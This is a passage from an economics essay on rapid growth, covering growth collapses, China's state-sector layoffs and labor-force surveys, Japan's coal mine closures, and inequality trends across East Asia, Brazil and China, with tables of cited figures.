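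A country one standard deviation higher on the index lost an extra 1.2 percentage points of growth a year, enough to leave income about 15 percent lower after 14 years. The pattern held without the rich countries, without Africa, and within Latin America and Africa separately. A second index, which used income inequality instead of ethnic division and the quality of government instead of democracy, gave a smaller effect of 0.7 points. Once he had accounted for the first index, a country's openness to trade, its government spending and its debt in the mid-1970s added almost no information about how badly it did.

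Korea, Turkey and Brazil illustrate the mechanism. Korea took the largest shock because it traded the most, but in 1980 its government devalued and tightened credit, and the economy was growing again after one bad year. Turkey's government borrowed abroad until lenders stopped in 1977–78, then delayed adjusting. When the adjustment came, farmers and workers bore the losses. In Brazil, no group would accept a loss because contracts tied wages and prices to past inflation. Inflation rose from 50 percent a year to more than 2,000 percent by 1990.

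These cases fit the formula better than they fit one of Rodrik's measures. He used democracy as a sign of good conflict management, yet generals ran Korea when it adjusted, and he notes that military rule made Turkey's adjustment easier. Because he controls for region, his estimate also compares countries mainly with their neighbors, so it cannot explain why East Asia as a whole did so well. Later work supports the broader idea with other measures. *Political Institutions and Growth Collapses* (Panizza, Gaviria and colleagues, 2011) found that countries with strong legal and political limits on their rulers recovered faster from shocks.

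Rodrik measured lost growth and inferred the conflict from the conditions that make it likely, rather than counting riots or revolutions. He did not find that fast growth caused the divisions. His results concern what happens when a shock hits a growing economy whose institutions are unprepared for it.

### How rarely rapid growth lasts

The collapses of the 1970s were extreme, but rapid growth often fades. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that across up to 142 countries since 1950, growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13 percent of the differences between countries' growth in the next. Countries growing far faster than the world average tend to drift back toward it, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This happens because very high growth usually reflects some temporary good luck, which there is no reason to expect again.

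One study identified 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew faster than 6 percent a year for at least eight years. Their median length was nine years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown. The exceptions were Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth sped up again. Median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, about the world average. Only Taiwan, Korea and China kept up the pace for more than 25 years.

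Nine of the 19 slowdowns began between 1973 and 1982, a decade of oil shocks and rising interest rates, which fits Rodrik's emphasis on outside events. *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that nearly all countries except the very richest have had both growth miracles and growth failures.

A country's growth rate predicts a sharp slowdown much better than its income does. Pritchett and Summers put the likelihood of one at 4.5 percent for a country with China's 2011 income but an average growth rate, and at 14.4 percent if it grew as fast as China. Raising income to $20,000 per person added only about one percentage point. Part of the difference between fast and slow growers is arithmetic, since a country growing at 2 percent has less room to slow down.

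For 2013 to 2023, their method predicted per-person growth of 5.0 percent a year in China, while continuing the previous trend would have given 9.7 percent. China's official figures show somewhat under 6 percent.

Pritchett and Summers suggest one political reason that rapid growth tends to regress to the mean. In many fast-growing countries, firms invest because they have a private understanding with people in power, which can be more profitable for them than any impartial law would be. When power changes hands, those understandings are worth little and investment stops. In Indonesia, the share prices of firms close to President Suharto moved with news about his health.

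One study of how political change affects growth covers 22 large moves toward democracy in countries that had been growing faster than 2 percent a year. It compares growth in the ten years ending three years before the change with growth in up to ten years after it. The table shows the cases in which growth before the change was above 5 percent.

| Country | Year of change | Growth per person before | Growth per person after |
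|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1975 | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Iran | 1979 | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| Portugal | 1976 | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan | 1992 | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Taiwan | 1987 | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Nigeria | 1979 | 5.8% | -2.4% |
| Ecuador | 1979 | 5.7% | -1.7% |
| Congo | 1992 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Indonesia | 1999 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Dominican Republic | 1978 | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Korea | 1987 | 5.4% | 5.6% |

Growth fell in all of the 22 cases except Korea, and the average drop was 3.5 percentage points. Pritchett and Summers's findings suggest that much of this drop would have happened anyway. The 22 countries averaged 4.8 percent growth before the political change. If the world average is 2 percent and countries keep about a third of their gap from it in the next decade, these countries would have slowed to about 2.9 percent without the change. That accounts for a little over half of the drop. Nine of the political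 changes took place between 1975 and 1985, so the years that followed included some or all of the 1980s slump.

We also can't infer what caused the change from the growth before it. A boom might have produced the pressure for reform, as Olson would expect, or the change might have come after the boom ended. Pritchett and Summers left out the last years before each change because output often falls then, a pattern closer to Davies's account.

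### What the comparisons cannot show

None of these researchers estimated a separate effect for growth above 7 percent a year, and there are few cases to estimate it from. If 20 percent of ordinary growth spells ended in political breakdown and very fast growth doubled that to 40 percent, a standard statistical test on only 21 completed episodes would still miss the difference about a third of the time, even if the 20 percent were known exactly. Small choices about which cases to count also matter. Iran is the case that best fits Olson's thesis, but Pritchett and Summers' dating method leaves it off the list of 28 fast episodes, even though they report that it grew 7.1 percent a year in the decade to 1976.

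The index of democracy is a poor measure of the instability Olson had in mind, because a government that falls to a mass uprising and one that negotiates its own exit can get similar scores. The index records Iran's revolution as a ten-point move toward democracy, the same kind of event as an orderly election in Taiwan.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out for booms than for slumps. A drought lowers income for a year whatever the government does, so it makes a good natural experiment. Nothing comparable produces 25 years of industrial growth. Stable governments attract investment, so fast-growing countries may look stable because stability helped them grow. That would hide any destabilizing effect of the growth itself.

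National averages also hide the people Olson was writing about. In the five-household example, average growth is 15 percent, and it would be the same if every household had gained equally. None of the studies of regime change distinguishes between these cases. Rodrik's inequality measure comes closer, but it records how unequal a country was in the 1970s, not who gained or lost during the boom. A direct test would need the middle household's income for each year, which few poor countries collected in the 1960s and 1970s.

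Even a reliable average might be little help to a government assessing its own risk. The essay in The American Interest compares the problem to the Comet, the first passenger jet. Engineers correctly expected most of its flights to be safe, but the few that crashed were what mattered.

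## Labor surveys on workers displaced during rapid growth

Household surveys can identify people who are hidden in national averages. Interviewers ask each person in a sample whether they have a job, want one or have stopped looking, and in a few surveys they also ask when and why the person's last job ended. These surveys are therefore the best evidence on how many displaced workers leave the labor force for good, which was only an assumption in the models.

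Most of the survey evidence on displaced workers comes from China, where state firms cut tens of millions of jobs in the late 1990s while output grew by about 9 percent a year. Far more workers across East Asia moved voluntarily, many from farms to better-paid work.

### Workers drawn off the land

Farming, forestry and fishing employed 63 percent of Korean workers in 1963, when the government's regular labor force survey began, and 18 percent in 1990. In Japan's census, the share was 49 percent in 1950 and 19 percent in 1970. Both shares fell by about 4.5 percent a year, a rate that halves the share in 15 years and is a little faster than Malaysia's. Taiwan's share fell from about 56 percent in 1952 to under 20 percent in 1980.

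Few of these people lost a job. More Koreans worked on farms in 1976 than in 1963. Farming's share of employment still dropped by some 18 points, because nearly all the new jobs were outside farming and young people took them. Their parents mostly stayed on the land until they retired. In Taiwan many factories opened in the countryside, so a family could keep its fields while a son or daughter worked nearby.

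China's migrants also moved for better pay, but the household registration system, or hukou, restricted them. It registers each person in a home locality, and registration works rather like local citizenship. In the 1990s people with urban registration had access to subsidized housing, health insurance and unemployment insurance. Rural people who moved to a city without urban registration were officially illegal, and the authorities could deport them. From 1995 the central government let migrants stay if they held four separate documents, including an employment card from the labor bureau back home. About 39 million migrants worked in the cities in 1997 and 145 million in 2009, according to *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China* (Feng, Hu and Moffitt, 2015).

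Because of hukou, urban statistics also miss many migrants who lose their jobs. These migrants usually can't register as unemployed in the city or afford to stay there without work, so they go home. In early 2009, after the financial crisis cut exports, a senior Chinese official estimated that about 20 million migrants had lost their jobs, yet the registered unemployment rate barely moved.

### How many people the state firms laid off

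In 1995 about 60 percent of China's urban workers still worked in the state sector. State-owned enterprises (SOEs) gave their workers lifetime employment, housing and health care, an arrangement known as the iron rice bowl. Rapid growth undermined this arrangement as new firms outside the state sector undercut the SOEs' prices throughout the 1980s and early 1990s. By the mid-1990s the SOEs' losses threatened the state banks that kept lending to them. In *Economic Restructuring and Retirement in Urban China*, Giles (2009) thinks the long delay before restructuring helped workers on the whole, because it gave the government time to phase in new pension, housing and health arrangements.

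Politics determined much of the pace of layoffs in China. The Communist Party's congress of September 1997 openly endorsed them, and officials then gave firms quotas for the percentage of staff to dismiss. To meet their quotas, some firms had to dismiss workers they needed, according to the political scientist William Hurst in *Xiagang*. Hurst also traced a machine tool plant in Hubei province that managers and workers took over in 1996 and 1997. By 2011 it was a commercial success with 40 percent of its former workforce.

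The Chinese name for these layoffs is xiagang, "stepping down from one's post." Officials preferred it because unemployment was embarrassing for a socialist state. A xiagang worker kept a formal tie to the firm and registered at a re-employment center, which paid a living allowance for up to three years along with pension, medical and unemployment insurance premiums. The local government, the firm and a social insurance pool each covered a third of the cost, according to a government white paper published in China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004). Cities with many failing factories therefore had more workers to support and less money to support them.

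Estimates of the number of displaced workers range from 21 million to 60 million, mostly because they count different things. The lowest comes from China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labor rights group that used ministry figures. The 2004 white paper counted only workers who registered at a center, so it left out anyone who lost their job before the centers opened in 1998. An earlier white paper, reported by China Daily (2002), counted all state-firm layoffs over four years. Researchers usually cite the 34 million estimate in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* (Giles, Park and Cai, 2006), which starts in 1995.

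The highest estimate of job losses includes the urban collectives, smaller firms that belonged to local governments or communities. Xu and Zuo (2023) report in *Liberalization to Inequality* that state employment fell from 109.5 million in 1995 to 69.2 million in 2002, and that the collectives lost 64 percent of their jobs between 1996 and 2002. The collectives had about 30 million workers in 1996, so the two sectors together lost roughly 60 million jobs. This total overstates layoffs because it includes workers who retired and workers who kept their jobs when a private owner bought the firm.

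| What the figure covers | Years | Total | Share of urban workers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-firm layoffs, ministry figures | 1994–2005 | 21 million | 0.8% |
| Workers registered at re-employment centers | 1998–2003 | 24 million | 1.8% |
| State-firm layoffs, 2002 white paper | 1998–2001 | 25.5 million | 2.9% |
| State-sector layoffs, Giles, Park and Cai | 1995–2001 | 34 million | 2.2% |
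| Net fall in state and collective jobs | 1995–2002 | about 60 million | 3.9% |

The last column divides each yearly average by 220 million urban workers, which is about midway between the totals for 1995 and 2004. The 1995 total was 183 million, calculated from a state sector of 109.5 million workers that made up 60 percent of it. The 2004 total was 265 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004*. The calculation assumes that nobody lost a job twice. The 2.9 percent for 1998–2001 would be 3.5 percent with the 1995 workforce and 2.4 percent with the 2004 workforce.

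Some of the layoffs in these totals may have happened earlier than recorded. Hurst argues that northeastern firms had already sent home perhaps millions of workers by the end of the 1980s without reporting it, so part of the surge after 1997 was the government acknowledging older unemployment. In *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat*, Solinger cites the economist Hu Angang's total of 46 million, or a third of existing jobs, which is much higher than the official totals.

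From the table, I estimate a rate of roughly 3 percent a year over the worst four years, or more if the collectives are counted. That is about twice the peak in the slow-adoption example from Levy Yeyati's model and less than half the peak in the fast-adoption one.

The rate is not high by American standards, since US employers lay off or discharge around 1 percent of their workers in a typical month. But many of those Americans had held their jobs only briefly, and US employers also hire a lot. A 45-year-old Chinese state worker had usually never looked for a job, and might lose health care as well as wages.

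### What the layoffs did to unemployment

China's official unemployment rate shows almost none of this displacement. It counts only people who register as unemployed, and many could not register or saw little point because benefits were so low. Feng, Hu and Moffitt built a better series from the Urban Household Survey, which the statistics bureau has run since the 1980s and which records whether each person is working, looking for work or doing neither. Their series runs from 1988 to 2009 and covers men aged 16 to 60 and women aged 16 to 55 with local urban registration.

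| Period | Official unemployment | Unemployment in the survey | Labor force participation | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 82.2% | 79% |
| 1995–2002 | about 3% | 6.2% | 78.2% | 73% |
| 2002–2009 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 74.2% | 67% |

The last column, participation multiplied by the share of participants who are not unemployed, fell by 12 points from the first period to the last. Higher unemployment accounts for less than 5 of those points, and the rest comes from people who were neither working nor looking for work. Even an accurate unemployment rate would therefore have left out about three-fifths of the fall in employment.

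Some of that fall came from rising college enrollment rather than layoffs. Enrollment grew from 1.1 million in 1998 to 5.5 million in 2006, which took many young people out of the labor force. The survey also changed in 2002, when its sample grew from 36,529 people to 92,337. In the 2015 version of the study, unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in 1995 to 8.8 percent in 2001 and 11.4 percent in 2002, so more than a third of the rise came in the year of the redesign. Feng and colleagues later lowered their average unemployment rate for the last period from 10.9 to 9.5 percent.

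The rise before 2002 is better supported, because two surveys with different faults gave nearly the same estimate. Between 1995 and 2001, the increase was 4.5 points in the household survey and 4.7 points in a separate survey of five large cities, which John Giles and Albert Park ran with Chinese colleagues. The five-city survey has its own weakness, since it asked people at the end of 2001 to recall their work histories back to 1996.

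Including migrants lowers the unemployment rate. Feng and colleagues did this, using census data to fill the gaps, and estimated unemployment after 2000 at 5 to 7 percent, which is ordinary for a country at China's income level. Both figures are correct for the groups they cover. The higher one, which excludes migrants, describes the people who lost the guaranteed state jobs known as the iron rice bowl.

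The damage was uneven within that group too. The 2015 estimates put average unemployment from 2002 to 2009 at 18.3 percent among women under 40 without a college education and at less than 2 percent among older people with a college education. At age 30, the unemployment rate was about 10 percent for women born in the 1970s and 3 percent for women born in the 1960s, though the gap had closed by about age 40. Another study of the same household survey, *Adjusting to Really Big Changes*, found that Chinese workers who started out in bad years caught up in earnings faster than their counterparts in rich countries usually do, suggesting that a bad start does less lasting harm in a fast-growing economy.

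### Who stopped working, and who got help

The five-city survey covered Fuzhou, Shanghai, Shenyang, Wuhan and Xi'an. Labor force participation in these cities fell from 83.3 percent in 1996 to 74.4 percent in 2001. Giles, Park and Cai found that economic shocks hit women and older workers hardest. In the same data, Giles found that 26.4 percent of working-age women and 18.5 percent of men had lost at least one job involuntarily.

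Public support was limited, and most people who left jobs lived on the earnings of others in their household. Giles, Park and Cai also found sharp declines in health benefits. Large shares of younger and middle-aged people out of work had no public support, and middle-aged women were much less likely than men to have any.

In September 2002 the labor minister, Zhang Zuoji, said that 90 percent of laid-off workers had received help from the program's centers and that almost all got regular allowances while out of work, according to Xinhua's *17 million former SOE employees get jobs in China* (2002). His ministry's survey of 66 cities that year found that 28 percent of people who called themselves xiagang were receiving benefits. Workers whose three years at a center had run out may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

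Zhang also said that 17 million of the 26 million workers laid off since 1998 had found new jobs. But *Economic Informalisation by Fiat* (Solinger 2001) cites a trade union study in which 48.7 percent of the "re-employed" were working for themselves and most of the others had only temporary work. *The Informalization of the Chinese Labor Market* (Park and Cai 2009) reports that by 2005 the state had no record of the jobs of 36 percent of urban workers. Many of those workers were migrants, who competed with former state workers for the same jobs and would take lower pay.

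The people who stopped working may have given up on finding a job or chosen to stop, and the two explanations have very different implications for the models. Giles leans toward choice, at least for older women. SOEs offered early-retirement pensions to shrink their payrolls, and retirees kept the pension for life even if they took another job. In the survey, people with these pensions were the slowest to return to work. Women with a college-age child were 60 percent more likely than other women to be working again within a year, presumably because they needed the money. If employers simply refused to hire older women, having a college-age child should have made less difference.

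That argument is partly right, but a 47-year-old whose firm presses them to take a pension so it can meet a layoff quota is hardly making a free choice. Pensions also don't explain why many people without one stopped working. Older women began returning to work after 2004, when demand for labor was strong, and this is better evidence against permanent loss. Many of them had evidently been waiting for work, which is a milder outcome than the lasting exit in Levy Yeyati's model. Even so, overall labor force participation stayed near 74 percent.

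Comparisons between regions give mixed evidence on whether faster displacement drives more people out of the labor force. The three regions with the most layoffs also had the largest rises in unemployment. One of them, the Northeast, lost 42 percent of its state-firm jobs between 1995 and 2002. But participation fell most in the Northwest, which was not among the three. Xu and Zuo compared prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, by how much they had relied on state and collective firms before the reform. Employment fell about 5 points more in a prefecture with the average share of state jobs than in one with none, and the average share of collective jobs added almost as much. Young people without a high school diploma lost the most work.

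Poverty was concentrated in a few places. Giles cites a national urban poverty rate of 5.1 percent in 2002, but a rate close to 17 percent in five northeastern cities whose mines or oil fields had run out.

### New firms, foreign investors and the next generation

Several economists have since studied the effects of the layoffs over the following decade, and their findings are hard to reconcile. The most optimistic account is *Reluctant Entrepreneurs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Fang and colleagues propose that SOE benefits had attracted many able people who might otherwise have started companies, and that the layoffs forced some of them to try. To test this, they took more than 5 million firms founded between 1993 and 2005 and followed them to 2020. They compared provinces with larger and smaller cuts in state employment, before and after 1998. Because provinces that cut more might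 have differed in other ways, they also predicted each province's cuts from its initial mix of industries.

A province where state employment fell by an extra 10 percentage points gained 7.5 percent more new firms a year, or about 2,050. The founders whom the layoffs pushed into business had higher profits and better survival than comparable founders, and this advantage lasted more than ten years. Xia (2025), in *The SOE Reform, Massive Layoff and Private Economy Boom in China*, reports that existing private manufacturers also benefited, hiring more, producing more and becoming more productive.

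This is convincing evidence that the layoffs helped the private economy, but it is much weaker evidence about what happened to the people laid off. The average province had about 3.5 million state workers in 1995, so an extra 10-point cut means about 350,000 lost jobs. The 2,050 new firms a year amount to fewer than one for every 100 of those jobs. Fang and colleagues also leave out the self-employed, who made up nearly half of the "re-employed" in the trade union study. The firms with the best results belonged to founders who entered the labor market after 1998, most of whom had never held a state job, and those with the worst results belonged to founders who started work before 1991. Much of the gain seems to have gone to younger people who in an earlier decade would have joined an SOE.

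Xu and Xu, in *Business Environment after SOE Reforms*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They collected city unemployment rates for 1989 to 2000 from government archives and matched them to company records. Cities where the reforms had caused more unemployment had fewer foreign firms and less foreign capital after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Xu and Xu give two reasons. Unemployment cut into city budgets, which made schools, hospitals and local administration worse. Residents who blamed foreign competition for their troubles also grew more hostile to Western countries, though attitudes to Russia did not change in the same way.

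Xu and Xu also find that state firms in these cities gained market share from both private and foreign firms, which is close to the opposite of what Fang and Xia found. Some of the conflict comes from what each study measures. Fang and colleagues rank provinces by how many state jobs disappeared, while Xu and Xu rank cities by how many people were out of work. A large cut could supply workers to a growing private sector in Shanghai or Nanjing, where Hurst thinks many of the genuinely new layoffs took place, but in a mining town it mostly produced unemployment. New firms can also multiply across a province while a few of its cities decline.

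I would put more weight on the evidence for new firms, because the predicted cuts partly guard against the obvious rival explanation. Old heavy-industry cities already had high unemployment and little to attract foreign investors, and that handicap is hard to separate from the effect of the layoffs.

Evidence on children is more limited. *The Rusted "Iron Rice Bowl"* (2024) uses a national survey of older Chinese people to compare the schooling of children whose parents were exposed to the layoffs with that of other children, across birth cohorts. The layoffs widened the education gap between the two groups. Universities were expanding fast at the time, so children in hard-hit families may have missed the decade's best chance to get a degree. The mothers who hurried back to work when a child reached college age were probably trying to prevent this.

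### Japan's coal miners

Japan closed most of its coal industry during its own period of rapid growth, but it treated the miners very differently. Cheap imported oil began to displace coal in the 1950s. Employment in the industry fell from about 300,000 in the late 1950s to around 50,000 by 1970, or roughly 13 percent a year.

The largest conflict was at Mitsui's Miike mine on the southern island of Kyushu. In December 1959 the company dismissed about 1,200 miners, several hundred of them union activists. It locked the union out in January 1960, and the strike that followed lasted until November. A rival union went back to work during the strike, and the strikers had to accept the dismissals.

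The miners did better in parliament, which passed a law in December 1959 giving displaced miners moving allowances and retraining. The government later built housing for those who relocated and subsidized employers who hired them. From 1963, a special passbook entitled a displaced miner to an allowance for up to three years while he looked for work. From 1967, a tariff on imported oil helped pay for the coal program. The tariff resembles the tax in Lehr and Restrepo's model because it fell on the fuel that was replacing coal, but the money went to people the government could identify by name.

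Most younger miners found work in the factories of Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka while national unemployment was below 2 percent. Older men often stayed behind. In the Chikuho coalfield on Kyushu, the share of residents on public assistance was many times the national average for years after the pits closed.

Japan, through its passbook, and China, through its re-employment centers, promised displaced workers similar support, an allowance for up to three years and help finding a job. Both governments also knew exactly who had been displaced. But Japan lost about 20,000 coal jobs a year in a workforce of more than 45 million, or 0.04 percent, while China's state firms laid off workers at around 70 times that rate. Japan could afford to treat each miner generously, and its booming factories were short of workers. China asked failing firms and the cities around them to provide two-thirds of the money.

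## Income records on who gained from rapid growth

Some of Japan's coal miners gained from the boom that closed their pits, and others lost. Income records show which outcome was more common across a whole country. Taiwan became more equal as it grew, Brazil became less equal, and China alternated between the two.

Very fast growth therefore does not have to widen inequality. It is harder to say why some countries avoided it.

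### Kuznets's prediction

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises when a farming country starts to industrialize and falls later. Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose every villager earns 1 and every city worker earns 3. While everyone lives in villages, the Gini coefficient is 0. It peaks at 0.27 when a little over a third of the people have moved to the city, then returns to 0 once everyone has. Nobody gets poorer, and everyone who moves triples their income. Kuznets also assumed that incomes are more unequal within cities than within villages, which would make the early rise steeper.

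Some governments and advisers took this as a reason for patience, since inequality would eventually correct itself. The evidence was thin from the start. Kuznets had figures for only a handful of mostly rich countries and called his paper 95 percent speculation. Comparisons between countries in the 1970s seemed to support him, but many of the middle-income countries were in Latin America, where inequality had much older causes. As figures for the same countries over time became available, they gave the theory much less support, according to a review of this research in Ravallion and Chen (2021), in *Is That Really a Kuznets Curve?*

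### Six fast growers compared

| Economy | Early Gini | Later in the fast period | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.56 (1953), 0.32 (1964) | 0.28 (1980) | 0.34 (2023) |
| Korea | 0.34 (1965) | 0.39 (1976) | 0.32 (2023) |
| Japan | 0.34 (1962) | 0.31 (1981) | 0.38 (2021) |
| China | 0.28 (1981) | 0.43 (2008) | 0.47 (2024) |
| Malaysia | 0.51 (1970) | 0.56 (1976) | 0.39 (2024) |
| Brazil | 0.50 (1960) | 0.59 (1980) | 0.51 (2024) |

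The Taiwanese figures come from household surveys, the first of which covered only a few hundred families, so the drop from 0.56 is probably exaggerated. The early Korean figures are estimates by the economist Hakchung Choo. Japan's come from a welfare ministry survey of household income after taxes and benefits. Brazil's come from censuses up to 1980 and a household survey for 2024. Malaysia's latest figure is from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Statistics on Income Inequality* (2025). China's first two figures are Ravallion and Chen's, and the last is from the official series, which gives higher values and stood at 0.49 in 2008.

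Because the methods differ, a gap of two or three points between countries means little. The 31-point gap between Taiwan and Brazil in 1980 is too large for differences in method to explain.

Taiwan's economy grew by more than 9 percent a year from 1964 to 1980 while its Gini fell. Korea's Gini rose during the government's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s, which favored large firms and skilled workers, and came down again in the 1980s. Malaysia started out about as unequal as Brazil and became much more equal.

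Brazil's military government took power in 1964, and output grew by about 11 percent a year from 1968 to 1973. Income inequality rose from a Gini of 0.50 in the 1960 census to 0.57 in the 1970 census, but that decade included several slow years, so the boom can't be the whole explanation. Economists at the time disagreed about the other causes. Albert Fishlow blamed the government, which had weakened the unions and let the minimum wage fall behind prices. Carlos Langoni blamed a shortage of educated workers, whose pay jumped when industry needed more of them. Both happened in the same decade, so censuses taken ten years apart can't separate their effects. Inequality stayed very high through the stagnation that followed the boom and fell substantially only after 2000, when schooling had spread and the government was raising the minimum wage and paying cash benefits to poor families.

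### Why China's inequality rose and fell

Ravallion and Chen built their Chinese series from official household surveys and adjusted it for higher prices in cities. The Gini coefficient was 0.27 in 1985 and 0.40 in 2001. The table below splits the series wherever it changed direction, with growth rates and ratios calculated from their income figures.

| Period | Yearly growth of average household income | City income ÷ rural income | Gini |
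|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1984 | 11.6% | 1.89 → 1.45 | 0.28 → 0.26 |
| 1984–1994 | 4.5% | 1.45 → 2.13 | 0.26 → 0.38 |
| 1994–1997 | 7.8% | 2.13 → 1.82 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| 1997–2008 | 8.8% | 1.82 → 2.54 | 0.35 → 0.43 |
| 2008–2014 | 10.0% | 2.54 → 2.13 | 0.43 → 0.39 |

Inequality fell in the two periods when incomes grew fastest and rose most in the period when they grew slowest. Five periods are too few to show that fast growth reduces inequality, but they are evidence against the idea that fast growth must increase it.

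The Gini coefficient followed the gap between urban and rural incomes almost exactly. Ravallion and Chen estimate that if this gap had stayed at its 1981 level, the Gini would not have peaked in 1994 or 2008.

They also tested Kuznets's explanation by holding incomes within cities and within villages at their 1981 levels and changing only the share of people living in cities. Simulated inequality stayed flat until the late 1990s and then fell slightly. One reason is that Chinese villages were more unequal than Chinese cities, the opposite of what Kuznets assumed.

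Ravallion and Chen think farm policy explains the turns better, because each fall in inequality coincided with a reform that helped farmers. In the early 1980s family farms replaced the collectives. In the mid-1990s the state raised its price for compulsory grain deliveries to the market level. Between 2004 and 2006 it abolished the agricultural tax, which took about 3 percent of rural income on average but a far larger share from the poor, because officials usually based it on the size of a family's land. The tax cut was worth 17 percent of net income to the poorest 6 percent.

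The first two reforms fit the timing well. The last fits less well, since the tax was gone by January 2006 and the city-country gap kept growing until 2009. Wages of rural migrants had also been rising since the early 2000s, which suggests that farms were running out of spare workers, as Arthur Lewis's model predicts. Ravallion and Chen accept that this may be part of the explanation.

Ravallion and Chen warn against assuming that inequality in China has passed its peak, because someone looking at the data in 1997 could have concluded that it peaked in 1994. Later figures partly support their caution. Jia (2025), in *Cai Fang on Beijing's income equality playbook*, translates an article in which Cai, a prominent Chinese economist, gives the official Gini as 0.491 in 2008, 0.462 in 2015 and 0.465 in 2024. The Gini stopped falling about a decade ago, though it has not resumed its earlier rise.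 The urban-rural income gap kept narrowing during that time, so Cai infers that income inequality within cities has been growing.

### What surveys miss at the top

All of these figures depend on what people tell interviewers they earn, and rich people often refuse to answer or report too little. Piketty, Yang and Zucman tried to correct for this with tax records in *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015* (2019), using a method from their 2017 working paper of the same title.

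Piketty and colleagues began with the official surveys and divided each household's income equally among its adults. From 2006 the tax authorities required anyone with taxable income above 120,000 yuan to file a special return. About 0.5 percent of urban adults did so, and their average income was 2.5 to 3 times the survey figure for the same share of the population. The researchers therefore relied on the surveys for the bottom 80 percent and the tax data for the top 0.5 percent, and scaled up survey incomes by a gradually increasing factor in between.

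Then they added income that never appears on a tax return, mainly profits private firms keep and the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes. They assumed people receive this income in proportion to their wealth.

Surveys alone put the richest 1 percent's share of all income in 2015 at 6.5 percent. Adding tax data raises the estimate to 11.5 percent, and including untaxed income raises it to 14 percent. The richest tenth's share rose from 27 percent in 1978 to 41 percent in 2015, compared with 47 percent in the United States and 33 percent in France. The poorer half's share fell from 27 to 15 percent over the same period.

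The poorer half still did well in absolute terms, with average income rising more than fivefold, or over 4 percent a year, while average income across the country rose ninefold. The poorer half in the United States gained nothing over the same years. Li, Meng and Zhang (2026), in *How Common Is the Prosperity?*, used different surveys covering 1988 to 2018 and also found that inequality rose because top incomes soared, not because the poor lost real income.

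This is far from what Olson feared, that a boom might make most people poorer. Chinese farmers came closest to it between 1985 and 1990. Average rural income grew by less than 1 percent a year and inequality within villages rose, so some poorer farmers probably lost income.

Wealth in China became concentrated even faster than income. The richest tenth held 40 percent of private wealth in 1995 and 67 percent in 2015. Piketty and colleagues call the wealth series provisional because it comes from four surveys and a magazine's list of the richest people in China. The state's share of national wealth fell from about 70 percent in 1978 to 30 percent in 2015, and private households' share of housing rose from half to 95 percent.

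National tax figures exist only for 2006 to 2010, so Piketty and colleagues applied the average correction for those years to every other year in their income series. As a result, the level of top incomes is better established than the trend, and a rise or fall at the very top after 2010 could easily go unnoticed. Ravallion and Chen also object that nobody knows how much income low and middle earners leave out when they answer surveys, so correcting only the top may overstate inequality. In their own series, the poorer half received 23 percent of income in 2014, compared with 15 percent in the series by Piketty and colleagues.

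Estimates of inequality also differ across surveys. Around its peak, China's Gini was 0.43 in Ravallion and Chen's series, 0.49 in the official one, and 0.533 in research by Ravi Kanbur and colleagues, summarized in VoxChina's *The Great Chinese Inequality Turnaround*. Ravallion and Chen's figure is lowest partly because they adjust for higher prices in cities. Kanbur and colleagues used university surveys with different samples.

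The sources agree more on timing. All of them show inequality rising from the mid-1980s, then starting to level off or fall between 2006 and 2010.

Piketty and colleagues attribute most of the rise in inequality to widening gaps within cities and within villages, while Ravallion and Chen stress the gap between city and country. Ravallion and Chen's own figures largely resolve this apparent conflict. They use a second measure, the mean log deviation, which splits exactly into inequality within the two sectors and inequality between them. About two-thirds of the rise from 1981 to 2009 came from within the sectors. After 2009, inequality within the sectors kept rising slightly, and all of the fall in overall inequality came from the narrowing gap between city and country.

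### What kept inequality low elsewhere

**Land reform.** After 1945 the governments of Japan, Korea and Taiwan broke up large estates and passed the land to the people who farmed it. Birdsall counts this among the main reasons growth was widely shared, since land gives a family a lasting income and a stake in stability. The timing fits in Taiwan, where the Gini fell most between 1953 and 1964. But war, inflation and the end of Japanese rule had wiped out many fortunes in the same years, so the effect of land reform is hard to isolate. Land reform also doesn't keep a country equal. China's farm reform divided the land fairly evenly too, but its Gini rose from 0.26 in 1984 to 0.43 in 2008.

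**Schooling.** East Asian governments spent their education budgets mainly on primary and secondary schools, while most developing countries favored universities for the elite. When many people can read blueprints and keep accounts, employers don't have to bid up the pay of a few. Korea provides a partial test. Its government greatly expanded university places around 1980, and the pay advantage of graduates shrank later in the decade. Langoni's explanation for Brazil is that educated workers were scarce, so employers bid up their pay. This evidence is better than the evidence for land reform, but it comes from a few countries where much else was changing.

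**Labor-intensive exports.** Factories making shirts or radios for export hired large numbers of people with little schooling. *The Return of the Policy That Shall Not Be Named* (Cherif and Hasanov, 2019) credits the growth model of Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan with much lower inequality, before taxes and benefits, than in most rich countries. That is doubtful for Hong Kong, whose official Gini before taxes and benefits was 0.54 in 2016. China's exports also boomed in the 2000s while its inequality rose. The location of the factories may have mattered more, since many of Taiwan's were within reach of farm families, while most of China's were in coastal cities.

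**Light taxes on farmers.** Birdsall notes that the East Asian governments mostly avoided the price controls and overvalued currencies that took income from farmers in Latin America. This policy gets less attention than land reform, but the Chinese record supports it more strongly. China's government took a lot from farmers, then eased off in steps, and inequality fell after each step.

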